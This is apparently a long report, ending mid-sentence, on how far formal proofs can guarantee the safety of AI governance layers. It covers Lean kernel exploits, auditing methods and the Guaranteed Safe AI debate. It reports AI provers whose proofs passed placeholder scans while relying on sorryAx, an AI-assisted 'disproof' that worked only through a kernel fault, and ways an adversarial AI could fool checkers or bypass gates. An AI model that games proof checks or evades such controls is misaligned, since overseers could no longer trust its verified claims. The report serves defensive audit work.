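Lean can accept a false proof even when its kernel has no fault. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a very short "proof" of the theorem produced by the security company Trail of Bits. The proof used a function that extracts part of a text. For an extremely large position, the function's logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. The proof combined the two results to conclude that an empty text equals a non-empty one.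 It needed an option that makes Lean trust compiled code, and Lean lists the use of this option among the proof's axioms.

A mismatch of this kind could affect LEANGUARD or Agenra, the gates that run compiled Lean code. The theorem about a gate's rule would still be true, but the compiled rule could give a different answer.

### What a second proof checker can catch

A developer can recheck a Lean proof with a program that other people wrote separately. A false proof then passes only if it exploits a fault in both programs. One such checker is nanoda, an independent implementation in Rust, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"*. Another, lean4lean, is less independent. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*, its code derives from the official kernel, so it probably shares some of the same faults.

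The release notes give the following information about each fault.

| Fault | First fixed in version | Result with other checking tools |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined variable in a definition | 4.32.1 | No effect on comparator |
| Missing check in nested data types | 4.32.2 | Comparator accepted false proofs; nanoda did not have the fault |
| Equality that depended on earlier questions | 4.33.1 | Nanoda caught both known exploits |
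| Proposition treated as data | 4.33.1 | Nanoda accepted the false proof; lean4lean probably did not have the fault |
| Overflow of the 32-bit reference count | 4.33.1 | No effect on nanoda |
| Errors in older versions of GMP | 4.33.1 | Checkers that do not use GMP catch the false results |

A second checker makes an attack harder but does not rule it out. Nanoda would have helped in most of these cases, but it has had faults too. In Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nat-rec-rules"*, a file defines the natural numbers with an incorrect induction rule, and nanoda accepted the resulting proof of False until its developers fixed the problem. Kumar also showed that a single proof could exploit both the nested-type fault in Lean and an unrelated fault in nanoda.

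Kang and Kim (2026) point out in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* that the soundness of a kernel is a claim about how a program behaves on every possible input, so no finite list of tests can establish it. Besides independent checkers, they suggest proving the kernel correct in another theory or keeping it small enough for people to check.

Lean's developers say that the three faults found at OpenAI require deliberately constructed input, so they pose little danger to a team that writes its own proofs in the ordinary way. Developers of a governance layer should take more care if they accept proofs written by an AI system, because the Collatz "disproof" shows that AI-assisted work can produce a proof that succeeds only because of a kernel fault.

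### Faults at the edges of earlier proofs

The lean-zip test report compares its findings with a 2011 study that tested compilers on random C programs generated by Csmith. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. They reported 325 faults to the developers of 11 compilers, including CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof covering much of its translation from C to machine instructions.

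CompCert produced wrong results because of six faults, all in the unverified part that first reads the C program. One affected the test −1 ≤ (1 && x). In C, the right side is always 0 or 1, so the test should always succeed, but it failed in the compiled program. CompCert had treated the numbers as unsigned, which turns −1 into 4,294,967,295 in 32 bits.

The researchers also found an error in CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. One instruction takes a 16-bit offset, which cannot go below −32,768. The model left out this limit, and CompCert generated an offset of −44,432. The next tool in the chain rejected the instruction, so no faulty program resulted.

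The researchers found faults in the optimising stage of every other compiler, but none in CompCert's, which is verified. After six years of processor time, they had found no wrong results from the development version of early 2011. By then, CompCert's main developer had extended the proof to some of the code in which they had found faults.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems that keep copies of data on several servers, and found 16 faults. Eleven were in or around the shim layer, the code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools and two were in specifications. They searched for more than eight months and found no faults in the protocols the servers use to coordinate, although mature unverified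 systems have many such faults.

Several of these faults could also occur in a permission gate. Verdi used line breaks to separate commands but did not mark line breaks inside a user's data, so a user could hide a second command inside a permitted one. Chapar assumed that the network never lost or duplicated a message, but sent messages by a method that allows both. In IronFleet, an operating-system signal at the wrong moment could make the verification tool accept an incorrect program.

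The specification faults did not make the current servers misbehave, but they would have let incorrect programs pass verification. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet to disable its protection against duplicate requests, and the program still passed. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew the specification omitted this protection and did not consider it part of the property they had proved. A check in a Chapar example could never fail because it only repeated the condition under which it ran.

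A Verdi server crashed while running code generated from a verified function. The server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, and the function that listed the missing requests called itself so many times that it ran out of memory. The proof did not limit the function's memory use, just as a proof over the real numbers does not limit the number of digits in a value.

The 16 faults do not show how trusted components compare in general, because Fonseca and colleagues studied only three research prototypes and excluded operating systems, the core of the verifiers and hardware from their search. They found no shim faults in IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components of the three.

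### The Patriot missile's clock

A tiny rounding error can grow in a system that runs for a long time, as happened in the Patriot, an American air-defence system whose software was not verified. On 25 February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 Americans. In *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the US General Accounting Office (GAO) traced the failure to the way the system converted time.

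The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers. To convert the count to seconds, the computer multiplied it by 0.1, but one tenth has infinitely many digits in binary (0.000110011…) and the computer's registers held only 24 bits. Skeel (1992), in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, calculated that the reported errors match a value cut off after 23 binary digits:

838,860/2^23 = 0.1 × (1 − 2^−20) ≈ 0.0999999046.

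The converted time therefore fell behind by about 0.000000095 seconds with every tick. After 100 hours, or 3,600,000 ticks, the total error was

3,600,000 × 0.1 × 2^−20 ≈ 0.3433 seconds.

The radar used the time to predict where a missile would appear next, and it searched only the range gate, the area around that point. GAO calculated how far the error would shift the range gate.

| Hours of operation | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
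|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These distances imply a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second. Elsewhere, GAO gives a Scud's speed as about 3,750 miles per hour, or 1,676 metres per second, which would make the final shift about 575 metres. Either shift was far too large for the system to track its target. Army officials told GAO that the system lost a target once the range gate had shifted by 50 percent, which would happen after about 20 hours, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

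Skeel noticed that the drift alone does not explain the failure. To track a missile, the system needs the time between two radar pulses, not the total time since it started. If the computer converts both times with the same slightly low factor, most of the error cancels. Over a one-second interval, the remaining error is about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud travels about 2 millimetres.

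The error stopped cancelling because of an incomplete repair. Programmers had added a more accurate conversion to help the Patriot deal with fast missiles, but they had not used it everywhere it was needed. The program therefore subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one, which left the full error of 0.3433 seconds and made the result worse than before the repair. A rounding bound proved for the original program would not have covered the modified one.

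The designers had also expected the Patriot to operate for only a few hours at one location. A proof that the clock error would not exceed 0.0687 seconds in runs of up to 20 hours could have been correct, but it would not have applied at Dhahran.

The Army had learned of the problem from Israeli data two weeks before the attack. On 21 February, the project office warned users about "very long run times" but did not say how long was too long. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Skeel notes serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all, so even a correct clock might not have prevented the deaths.

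### Processors that silently compute wrong results

The Patriot's processor carried out its instructions correctly, but some processors do not, because of small manufacturing defects that the manufacturer's tests missed. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) describes processor cores at Google that occasionally return a wrong result but otherwise seem to work normally. Google found a few of these cores per several thousand machines. A developer cannot use this rate to determine how often a governance layer would make a wrong decision, because it is a rate of defective cores, not of wrong results.

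Software proofs, including the seL4 proof, assume that the hardware works correctly, so they do not cover these errors. A defective core could miscalculate a·u − b in a safety filter, or report that two different names match in a permission gate, even if the program had a complete proof in finite precision.

A safety margin does not reliably help either, because a defective core can return a result wrong by any amount. A layer can instead run each check on two separate processors and block the action if the results differ. Repeating the check on the same core protects less, because the defect may produce the same wrong answer twice.

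## How auditors test a verification claim

An auditor who receives a governance layer with a proof has to work out which faults the proof rules out. It makes sense to start with checks a computer can do almost unaided and finish with measurements of the running system.

### Replaying the proof and listing its axioms

The auditor first rechecks the proof on a separate machine, because a developer's report of success may come from an old build or a faulty installation. Lean's comparator, launched in June 2026 according to Lean's timeline, does this in a sandbox so that the submitted files cannot interfere with the check. The auditor supplies a file with the theorem's statement, and the developer supplies one with the proof. According to Lean's instructions, a successful run guarantees that the proof establishes the auditor's statement, uses only axioms the auditor has permitted, and passes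 Lean's kernel. This guarantee assumes that the sandbox is secure and that the kernel is correct, or that nanoda is correct if the auditor adds it as a second checker.

Replay catches invalid proofs and proofs of a different statement. The list of axioms shows which statements the proof uses without proving them. Lean's command "#print axioms" lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs at most three standard axioms. If sorryAx is on the list, a step is missing.

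Searching the proof's text for the placeholder "sorry" is not enough to find missing steps. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) tested AI provers on 659 competition problems. One prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, appeared to solve 44 of them using the paper's search method with 128 attempts per problem. All 44 proofs compiled and passed a scan for the placeholder, but 19 depended on sorryAx, the axiom that "sorry" invokes, so the real total was 25. Excluding such proofs also reduced the total from 27 to 16 with 32 attempts, and from 18 to 10 and from 13 to 9 without the search method.

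The list leaves out the theorem's own hypotheses, so an auditor will find them only by reading the theorem's statement. For example, "rounding errors never exceed 10^−6" appears in the list if the developer declares it as an axiom, but not if the developer makes it a hypothesis.

### Testing for vacuous theorems

A theorem with contradictory hypotheses passes both of these checks, because every statement follows from a contradiction. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) describes a mechanical test that replaces the theorem's conclusion with VacQ, an arbitrary proposition about which Lean has no information, and runs the original proof again. If the proof still succeeds, it never used the real conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses contradict each other.

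A faulty theorem about the zeros of the Fresnel integral, a function from optics, prompted the test. The source listed the zeros in one quarter of the complex plane by distance from the origin, but the Lean translation assumed a list ordered by real part. No such list exists because the real parts come arbitrarily close to 0, so none is smallest. The proof compiled, and every other method in the comparison accepted the translation.

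The test needs a finished proof and can raise false alarms. Mei and Douglas's vacuity checks flagged 12 of 617 statements collected from research projects, and experts found real defects in 4 of the 12. The test can also miss a vacuous theorem if the proof never uses the contradiction. For example, the *Governable AI* proof assumes that no two files share a hash, which is false for SHA-256, but it never derives a contradiction from that assumption. A Lean version of the proof would fail once VacQ replaced the conclusion, so the test would not flag it.

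Auditors can avoid this problem by asking for concrete values that satisfy every hypothesis at once, since no such values exist if the hypotheses contradict each other. These values should also include something that the safety rule restricts, to exclude an empty rule like the one Moon and Varshney found.

### Comparing the formal statement with the claim

The auditor next compares the formal statement with the developer's claim in prose. The two can come to differ while AI agents work on a difficult proof. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP*=RE*, Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) supervised agents that wrote 126,367 lines of Lean for a theorem in quantum complexity theory. One lemma had to construct a measurement close to a given one, in the same mathematical space. An early version accepted a trivial measurement in an unrelated space, so its proof compiled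 but was useless for the next step. Restoring the intended statements raised the number of visible gaps from one to a peak of ten before the agents closed them all. The team added a scanner for hypotheses that repeat a theorem's conclusion, and an author of the original proof audited the main statements.

*ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) gives a checklist for this comparison. The auditor checks that the hypotheses match the claim, the conclusion is as strong as claimed, and "for every" and "there exists" come in the same order. The order matters for the corridor robot. "For every speed error there is a safe speed" is weaker than "there is a speed that is safe for every error", because the first lets the robot choose its speed after learning the error.

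The checklist also covers default values. Lean gives every division a result and defines x/0 as 0. Suppose a specification counts a car as safe whenever its distance from an obstacle is at least its stopping distance, v²/(2B), where B is its braking power. A car with no brakes has B = 0, so Lean calculates a stopping distance of 0 and the car counts as safe at any speed.

Mickus and Petkevičius's maturity model, published in November 2026, gives each theorem two grades. The technical level measures how complete the proof is:

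- **Level 0:** The claim and its proof exist only in prose.
- **Level 1:** Lean accepts the statement, but the proof has a gap or uses an axiom that the developer added.
- **Level 2:** The theorem's own proof is complete, but it relies on unfinished results or on compiled code, or the computer runs out of memory when saving it.
- **Level 3:** The proof and everything it depends on are complete and reproducible, and use only standard axioms.
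- **Level 4:** The theorem also meets the standards of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and its maintainers have reviewed it.

The credited level also depends on how the developer states the claim, and it cannot exceed the technical level. A theorem that covers only a special case of the claim gets at most 2, and one that is weaker than the claim in other ways gets 0. Suppose a developer claims that the robot is safe for any cycle length but proves this only for a half-second cycle. The theorem has a technical level of 3 and a credited level of 2. If the proof also assumes that the wheels never slip and the claim doesn't mention this, the credited level is 0.

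Mickus and Petkevičius graded ten projects on a platform where people and AI agents try to prove that faster methods of multiplying whole numbers exist. The platform marked five as proved, but only three established the full claim. In a separate session, an AI agent produced 21 valid theorems for a harder target, but none helped close its remaining gap. One auditor compared the statements, and the grades rely on the platform's own checks of other people's proofs.

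Checking the statement separately from the proof lets auditors handle proofs too long for anyone to read. Auditors checked the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis by confirming that its statement matched Mathlib's definition and running independent checkers on the proof. Mathlib has no standard definition of a safe robot or a permitted refund, so a person has to judge whether a governance layer's specification is right. The maturity model also does not cover the program or the physical system.

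### Comparing the system model with the code

A developer can connect the model to the program by running the proved code itself, by proving that each translation step preserves the relevant property, or by comparing the two on random inputs. *Algebraic World Model* (Pan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows which errors this kind of check can find. Its system learns the rules of an unfamiliar puzzle game by playing it, writes them in both Python and Lean, and proves whether a level can be won.

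Researchers planted 48 errors in three game models and tried to detect them in two ways. One was a Python program that checked certificates, the data supporting each proof. The other was the Lean proof assistant combined with a separate audit of the theorem statements.

| Planted error | Found by Python checker | Found by Lean and statement audit |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid certificate | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
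| Mismatch between Python and Lean models | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Reversed bound | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Vacuous statement | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Wrong rule in the model | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Wrong goal or version of the model | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

Lean's kernel would have accepted the vacuous statements, which only the statement audit flagged.

No proof checker could have found the wrong rules, because a checker only tests whether a proof's conclusion follows from the model it is given. If the model leaves out a move that the game allows, the checker gets the same input as it would if the game didn't allow that move, so it gives the same result. Someone has to compare the model with the game to find the error.

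Wrong rules also appeared that nobody had planted. Pan and colleagues built two levels that cost at least 19 and 36 units to win, then set each budget one unit too low. In all six runs, their system produced a valid proof that its model of the level could not be won. But two of the proofs gave minimum costs that were too high, 20 and 47, because the models left out moves that the lowest-cost solutions used. The system corrected both after learning only that a lower-cost solution existed. In a governance layer, the equivalent error would be a model that leaves out a route around the gate.

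A proof can still help an auditor find a wrong rule. Pan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 a game model with one wrong rule, a valid proof based on that model, and access to the game itself. On the easier level, Claude found a move that contradicted the model in 16 of 42 runs. It succeeded in 29 when it had a list of the rules the proof used, and in 30 when it knew which rule was wrong. On the harder level, the corresponding results were 1, 3 and 5 out of 21 runs.

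### Comparing the code with the deployed system

The deployed system may run a different version of the code from the one the auditor examined. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* proposes tying every safety claim to a cryptographic hash of the file it concerns and to the test conditions, such as the machine-learning framework version. An automated check can then block a deployment if the hash or the conditions have changed. This would catch an outdated rule file, or a new library version that might add numbers in a different order.

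A matching hash does not show that every action passes through the layer, so the auditor also has to try to reach the database or the motors by another route.

### The assurance case

A proof covers only part of the argument that a system is safe. An assurance case sets out the whole argument by dividing a main claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. The evidence can include proofs, tests, measurements and inspections.

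Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe what the argument has to show. The developer first establishes that the requirements would make the system safe in its surroundings. Three further tasks then connect the requirements to the finished system:

- **Intent:** the specification meets the requirements. For the robot, this is the proof that its speed rule keeps p ≥ 0.
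- **Correctness:** the program meets the specification. This includes the bound on rounding errors.
- **Innocuity:** everything else in the system is harmless. For example, the robot's logging software must not delay a control cycle.

Bloomfield and Rushby also explain why testing alone cannot establish very high levels of safety. If all we know about a system is that it has run for n hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failure is only about 50 percent. Airliners need a catastrophic failure rate of no more than about one in a billion hours, or about 115,000 years. But if analysis has already given 95 percent confidence that the system has no faults, n hours without failure support a prediction of about 10n more failure-free hours. A proof can contribute to that confidence, but only as far as the auditor trusts its assumptions.

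### What aviation guidance requires

Civil aviation has detailed guidance on using proofs as evidence. DO-178C covers airborne software, and its supplement DO-333 is RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011). Brown, Delseny and colleagues, in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, described the drafting group's proposals in 2010. An applicant who relies on a formal analysis would have to show that:

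- the model has a precise mathematical meaning, and the analysis never declares a property true when it may be false;
- each formal requirement is a conservative representation of the requirement in prose;
- every assumption of the analysis holds;
- the requirements specify an output for every input condition, and input conditions for every output;
- the code has no unintended dependencies between inputs and outputs, and no unidentified dead code; and
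- the properties proved for the source code still hold after compilation.

HCSS's slides, *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011), also apply the word "conservative" to formal models, meaning that a model should never make the software it describes look safer than it is. By this standard, an exact-arithmetic model of a floating-point program would be acceptable only if the developer added a bound on the rounding error, as HELIX does with its margin.

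Proofs can replace some tests. Military Embedded Systems reports that Airbus used proofs instead of unit tests for some low-level requirements on the A380. But Brown and colleagues state that testing the executable program will always be mandatory. The analysis tools need scrutiny too, and NASA's *DO 330 case studies KT* describes a project that examined soundness problems in three kinds of formal-methods tools.

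Neural networks do not fit this approach well, because their weights come from training, not from written requirements that an auditor can trace. In the June 2025 revision of their report, Bloomfield and Rushby judge that developers cannot yet understand learned components well enough for traditional assurance. They recommend trusting these components as little as possible and guarding them with simpler systems, the innermost of which should be conventional software. A governance layer fits this pattern. But a guard may itself need machine learning to perceive its surroundings, for instance to detect other cars. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest reducing this risk by using several different methods of perception and narrowly defining the operating conditions.

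### An audit of the corridor robot

Suppose a developer advertises a "formally verified" layer that keeps the corridor robot from hitting the wall. The layer uses the earlier rule with margins for sensor error, speed error and late cycles, which allows a speed v between −Vmax and Vmax if

p̂ − Δ − (T + τ)(v + δ) ≥ 0,

where T = 0.5 seconds, Δ = 0.02 metres, δ = 0.1 metres per second, τ = 0.01 seconds and Vmax = 10 metres per second. The developer supplies a Lean proof, a C program that uses 32-bit floating point, and the robot.

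The proof passes the replay and uses only standard axioms. To rule out contradictory hypotheses, the auditor looks for values that satisfy them all, such as a true distance and reading of 3 metres, a chosen speed of 5.74 metres per second and no errors. The robot must also have a legal speed when it touches the wall. This requires a Vmax of at least 0.1 + 0.04/0.51, or about 0.18 metres per second, and the robot's Vmax is 10.

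The auditor then checks how the Lean file defines T. If the developer wrote 1/2 without marking it as a real number, Lean would have divided whole numbers and got 0. The proof would still have passed every earlier check, but the theorem would be true only for cycles of up to 0.01 seconds. At 3 metres, a program generated from this model would allow the top speed of 10 metres per second, and the robot would travel 5 metres in half a second.

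For distances of up to 10 metres, rounding in the C program can make the left side of the test too large by up to 0.000003 metres. The developer can cover this by adding 0.000003 to Δ. A failed sensor is more dangerous because it may return NaN, which makes every "less than" or "at least" comparison with the result false. A program that rejects a command when the left side is below 0 would then accept every speed within the limits, while one that accepts a command only when the left side is at least 0 would reject them all. The Lean proof cannot reveal this difference because every reading in the model is a real number.

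The remaining assumptions need other evidence.

| Assumption | Evidence for it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel is correct | An independent checker also accepts the proof | A proof of False that the kernel accepts |
| Every reading is within 0.02 metres of the true distance | Calibration with a separate instrument, on every wall surface | A reading that is wrong by 0.03 metres, perhaps at a glass wall |
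| No cycle lasts longer than 0.51 seconds | Worst-case timing analysis and timestamps from long runs | One cycle of 0.52 seconds |
| The wall does not move, and nothing stands in front of it | Inspection of the corridor and control of access | A sliding door or a box on the floor |
| Every motor command passes through the layer | Inspection of the wiring and attempts to bypass the layer | A remote control connected directly to the motors |
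| The robot runs the audited program | A matching hash of the installed file | A different hash after an update |
| The actual speed stays within 0.1 metres per second of the chosen speed | Measurements on every floor, including while the robot changes speed | A change of speed that takes too long |

The speed assumption fails when the robot has to brake hard. From 3 metres away, the rule allows 5.74 metres per second, which brings the robot to 0.13 metres from the wall after half a second. With an accurate reading, the rule then allows at most about 0.12 metres per second. The model treats this drop in speed as instantaneous. To stop within 0.13 metres, a real robot would have to brake at 5.74²/(2 × 0.13), or about 127 metres per second squared, which is 13 times the acceleration of gravity. Its wheels cannot brake that hard, so the robot hits the wall even though it has followed the rule.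 The developer needs a model in which the controller sets the acceleration, as in the earlier example of the braking vehicle, and a new proof for that model.

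## The dispute over what proofs can guarantee about AI

The audited robot hits the wall because its model lets the speed change instantly. An engineer can fix this with a better equation of motion. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can write good enough models of the harms they fear most from AI, such as engineered viruses, attacks on infrastructure and manipulation. They have mostly argued in position papers, talks and online comments, so most of what follows is expert judgement.

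### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes the main proposal, which is a system with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, as the system model does in a governance layer. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The AI's outputs reach the world only if the verifier approves them.

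Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Part | Scale | A low grade | A middle grade | A high grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0–5 | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 4: models proved consistent with the laws of physics |
| Specification | 0–7 | 2: ordinary language, interpreted by an AI | 3: hand-written formal rules for a few properties | 7: everything people want, in every situation |
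| Verifier | 0–10 | 2: a standard set of tests | 6: sampling that would cover every case if it ran forever | 9: a proof, or a proved limit on the probability of failure |

They consider a guarantee strong only if the verifier reaches level 8 or above. The corridor robot's specification, p ≥ 0, is at level 3, and its proof is at level 10 because it is short enough for a person to read. A high grade for one part does not make up for a low grade elsewhere. For example, a perfect proof about a poor simulator shows only that the AI is safe in the simulator.

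The world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose a proof covers n steps, and the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε in each. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the system then meets its specification with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n.

With ε = 0.0001, this is 99 percent over 100 steps but 37 percent over 10,000. They suggest deploying a system for a limited time and then verifying it again. That makes each proof easier, but if the second proof uses the same model with the same ε, the risk keeps accumulating at the same rate.

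They argue that testing alone can't give this kind of assurance. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its restrictions within a day of its release. They also say that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that deeper engineering theory later cut the rate to below 0.4 percent per decade. But bridge engineers don't usually supply formal proofs, so the example supports good models more than theorem proving.

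### The argument that only proof is enough

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the stronger claim that proof is the only path to controlling AI more capable than people. They assume an adversary that searches for every flaw. Passing a test shows that a system withstood the attacks its testers thought of, and a cleverer attacker will think of others. An attacker can also fake evidence, but no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem. Proofs are also easy to check, since one checker is only 300 lines of Python. People could therefore let an untrusted AI write both a program and its proof, as long as it doesn't write the checker. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark sets the standard that harm should be impossible under the laws of physics.

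The false proofs that Lean accepted in 2026 show that an AI may be able to fool a particular checker, even though it can't make a false theorem true. Using a very small checker reduces that risk.

Tegmark and Omohundro use Gödel's completeness theorem to argue that proof is necessary. The theorem states that anything true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find.

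The theorem supports a weaker conclusion, that if safety can't be proved from the axioms, it fails in at least one "model", which here means any imaginable world where the axioms hold. That world may not be ours. Suppose the axioms about the corridor don't rule out a box on the floor. Then nobody can prove that the robot never hits anything, even if the corridor stays empty and the robot never does. For a fully specified computer with finitely many states, every true safety property has a proof, because one could in principle check every state, but that proof may be far too long for anyone to find.

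The argument is still good advice when there is an adversary, who might put a box in the corridor. It gives designers a reason to build systems whose safety is easy to prove.

An adversary can also attack the assumptions of a proof. In the discussion of Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* (2024), Omohundro describes the Rowhammer attack, in which a program accesses some rows of a memory chip in a pattern that flips bits in neighbouring rows. A proof that treats memory as perfectly reliable doesn't cover this attack. Omohundro proposes including the chip's physics in the proof and stating every security claim relative to a specified class of attackers.

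Tegmark and Omohundro describe physical devices as only approximately equivalent to computations, and they list bounding the error as a problem to solve. They do not assume that an exact model is available, so their proposal needs proofs with margins, like the one for the repaired robot rule.

In an older objection, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel warned that a safety proof could lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories are accurate in ordinary conditions and that a specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. A governance layer is much more likely to fail because of a wet floor or a forgotten set of credentials than because of new physics.

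### Missing models and missing data

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that strong guarantees about the physical world are not achievable in the near term. Proofs apply to systems of symbols, while physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules that a prover could use. Even with such rules, the prover would need detailed data about the initial state of the world. Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers formally verified some properties of the software, which guaranteed nothing about the physical landing.

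Biology shows how large the problem is. Dickson notes that a leading simulation from 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Society may be even harder to simulate, because whether a chatbot's answer misinforms people depends on who reads it and what they do with it.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. It needs to be a sound overapproximation, which allows for everything that can happen and perhaps some things that can't. For example, a model might state only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. The corridor robot's margins work the same way, because the proof requires only that a reading be within 2 centimetres of the true distance.

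This answers the claim that a guarantee requires a perfect model and complete data, but leaves open whether engineers can find bounds that are both true and narrow enough to be useful. Ammann mentions a Google DeepMind table-tennis robot that learned in a simulation where three extra springs stood in for the bat's soft rubber. The simulation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but Ammann acknowledges that the simulation's error has no certified bound.

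The two sides have argued most concretely about machines that make DNA. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that such a machine should not operate without a proof of safety. Dickson took such a proof to require simulating whole human bodies. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) said it would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Omohundro replied that the machine would only compare each requested sequence with a list that a biosafety board had approved. This is the kind of theorem needed for a permission gate, and it is much easier to prove and involves no biology. The board has to assess the biology instead, and a scientist with a new sequence has to wait for its decision.

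Ammann suggests a more ambitious test for viruses. A model would check whether each pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells could let the virus in, and the machine would refuse the sequence if any pairing might. This is an overapproximation because it would also block some useful gene therapies. Ammann says the full plan is too hard for current technology. The plan would also need other tests for sequences that encode toxins or crop diseases, since these can do harm without a virus entering a human cell.

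Ammann also quotes the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, who objects that nobody can prove safety in an open world because nobody can perfectly quantify what they don't know. Ammann responds by proposing a narrower proof. A specification can list the states a system must avoid, and the verifier can check that a simpler backup controller could still recover the system after the next few steps. The layer switches to the backup before recovery becomes impossible. This shortens the proof, but someone still has to recognise the dangerous states and verify that the backup works.

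Ammann and Dickson agree more about where the method applies than their conclusions suggest. Ammann thinks it suits well-understood domains such as electricity grids and supply chains, but is unpromising for chatbots or for problems that depend on what individual people do.

### Moving the difficulty into the world model

Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool that tests software on random inputs, and supports formal verification as one method among several. In the talk, Hatfield-Dodds's main objection is that Guaranteed Safe AI moves the problem without solving it, because the developer must then show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend time on threat modelling, which means listing the possible dangers and examining each directly.

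Dalrymple and colleagues had already answered a similar objection. They argued that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit, so that regulators and outside experts can challenge them.

A proof helps if its assumptions are easier to check than the claim it proves. For the corridor robot, an engineer can measure sensor error, cycle length and brakes instead of checking the neural network's behaviour at every possible distance. The auditor found the braking fault because the model specified how speed changes. To prove that a chatbot's answer couldn't hurt anyone, the developer would need a model of everyone who might read it, which is no easier to check than the answer itself.

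In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds added that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when asked whether the method is feasible, but about the dangers of near-future AI when asked why it matters. Ammann's post offers a partial answer, which is that many narrow applications, such as verified software for power and water systems, could together limit the damage that any AI or malicious person could do. This is plausible, but it makes the proposal more a way to protect infrastructure from AI than to make a general-purpose AI safe.

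Hatfield-Dodds also remarked that monitoring a system during operation would be pointless if its safety were really guaranteed. That would be true of an unconditional guarantee, but these theorems hold only if the model is right, and a monitor such as ModelPlex checks whether measurements still agree with the model.

The comment called the proposal "vaporware", meaning a product announced but never delivered. Another commenter called this unfair, since the proposal was less than a year old and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) was funding projects that would test it. Two ARIA documents describe this work, but they are plans and don't settle the argument. *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) describes a planned early demonstration in a field such as balancing electricity grids, where full deployment could be worth billions of pounds. *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2* divides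 the work into tools for writing and checking models, and applications in fields such as software verification and hardware security.

### Rounding errors in a large language model

Hatfield-Dodds also objects that a proof that assumes exact arithmetic, treating a language model's floating-point numbers as real numbers, would reach irrelevant conclusions. The objection adds that even a small language model has billions of parameters, far too many for verification tools.

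Few people dispute the point about size. Ammann largely agrees with it, and Omohundro doubts that anyone can usefully verify a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The point about real numbers is too broad. Teuber and colleagues proved their results on robust control envelopes over the real numbers, and the conclusions carry over to hardware whose total error stays within the stated bound. But such a bound is very hard to obtain for a large language model.

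One of the projects Goldhaber and Omohundro proposed in their post was a library of machine-learning methods with provable bounds on their behaviour. In the discussion of the post, Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet against this project, citing the variety of number formats and the unpredictable behaviour of graphics processors. Omohundro replied that a proof doesn't have to predict the exact result, because it can calculate an interval that contains every possible result and show that the interval stays outside the unsafe region.

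Another commenter objected that for a model such as Meta's Llama 3 405B, with 405 billion parameters and 8-bit arithmetic, the intervals would become uselessly wide. Simple interval methods assume that every error takes its worst value and that each later layer magnifies it as much as possible. Suppose each of 100 layers could at worst double an error. An error of 0.01 at the start would then lead to a bound of

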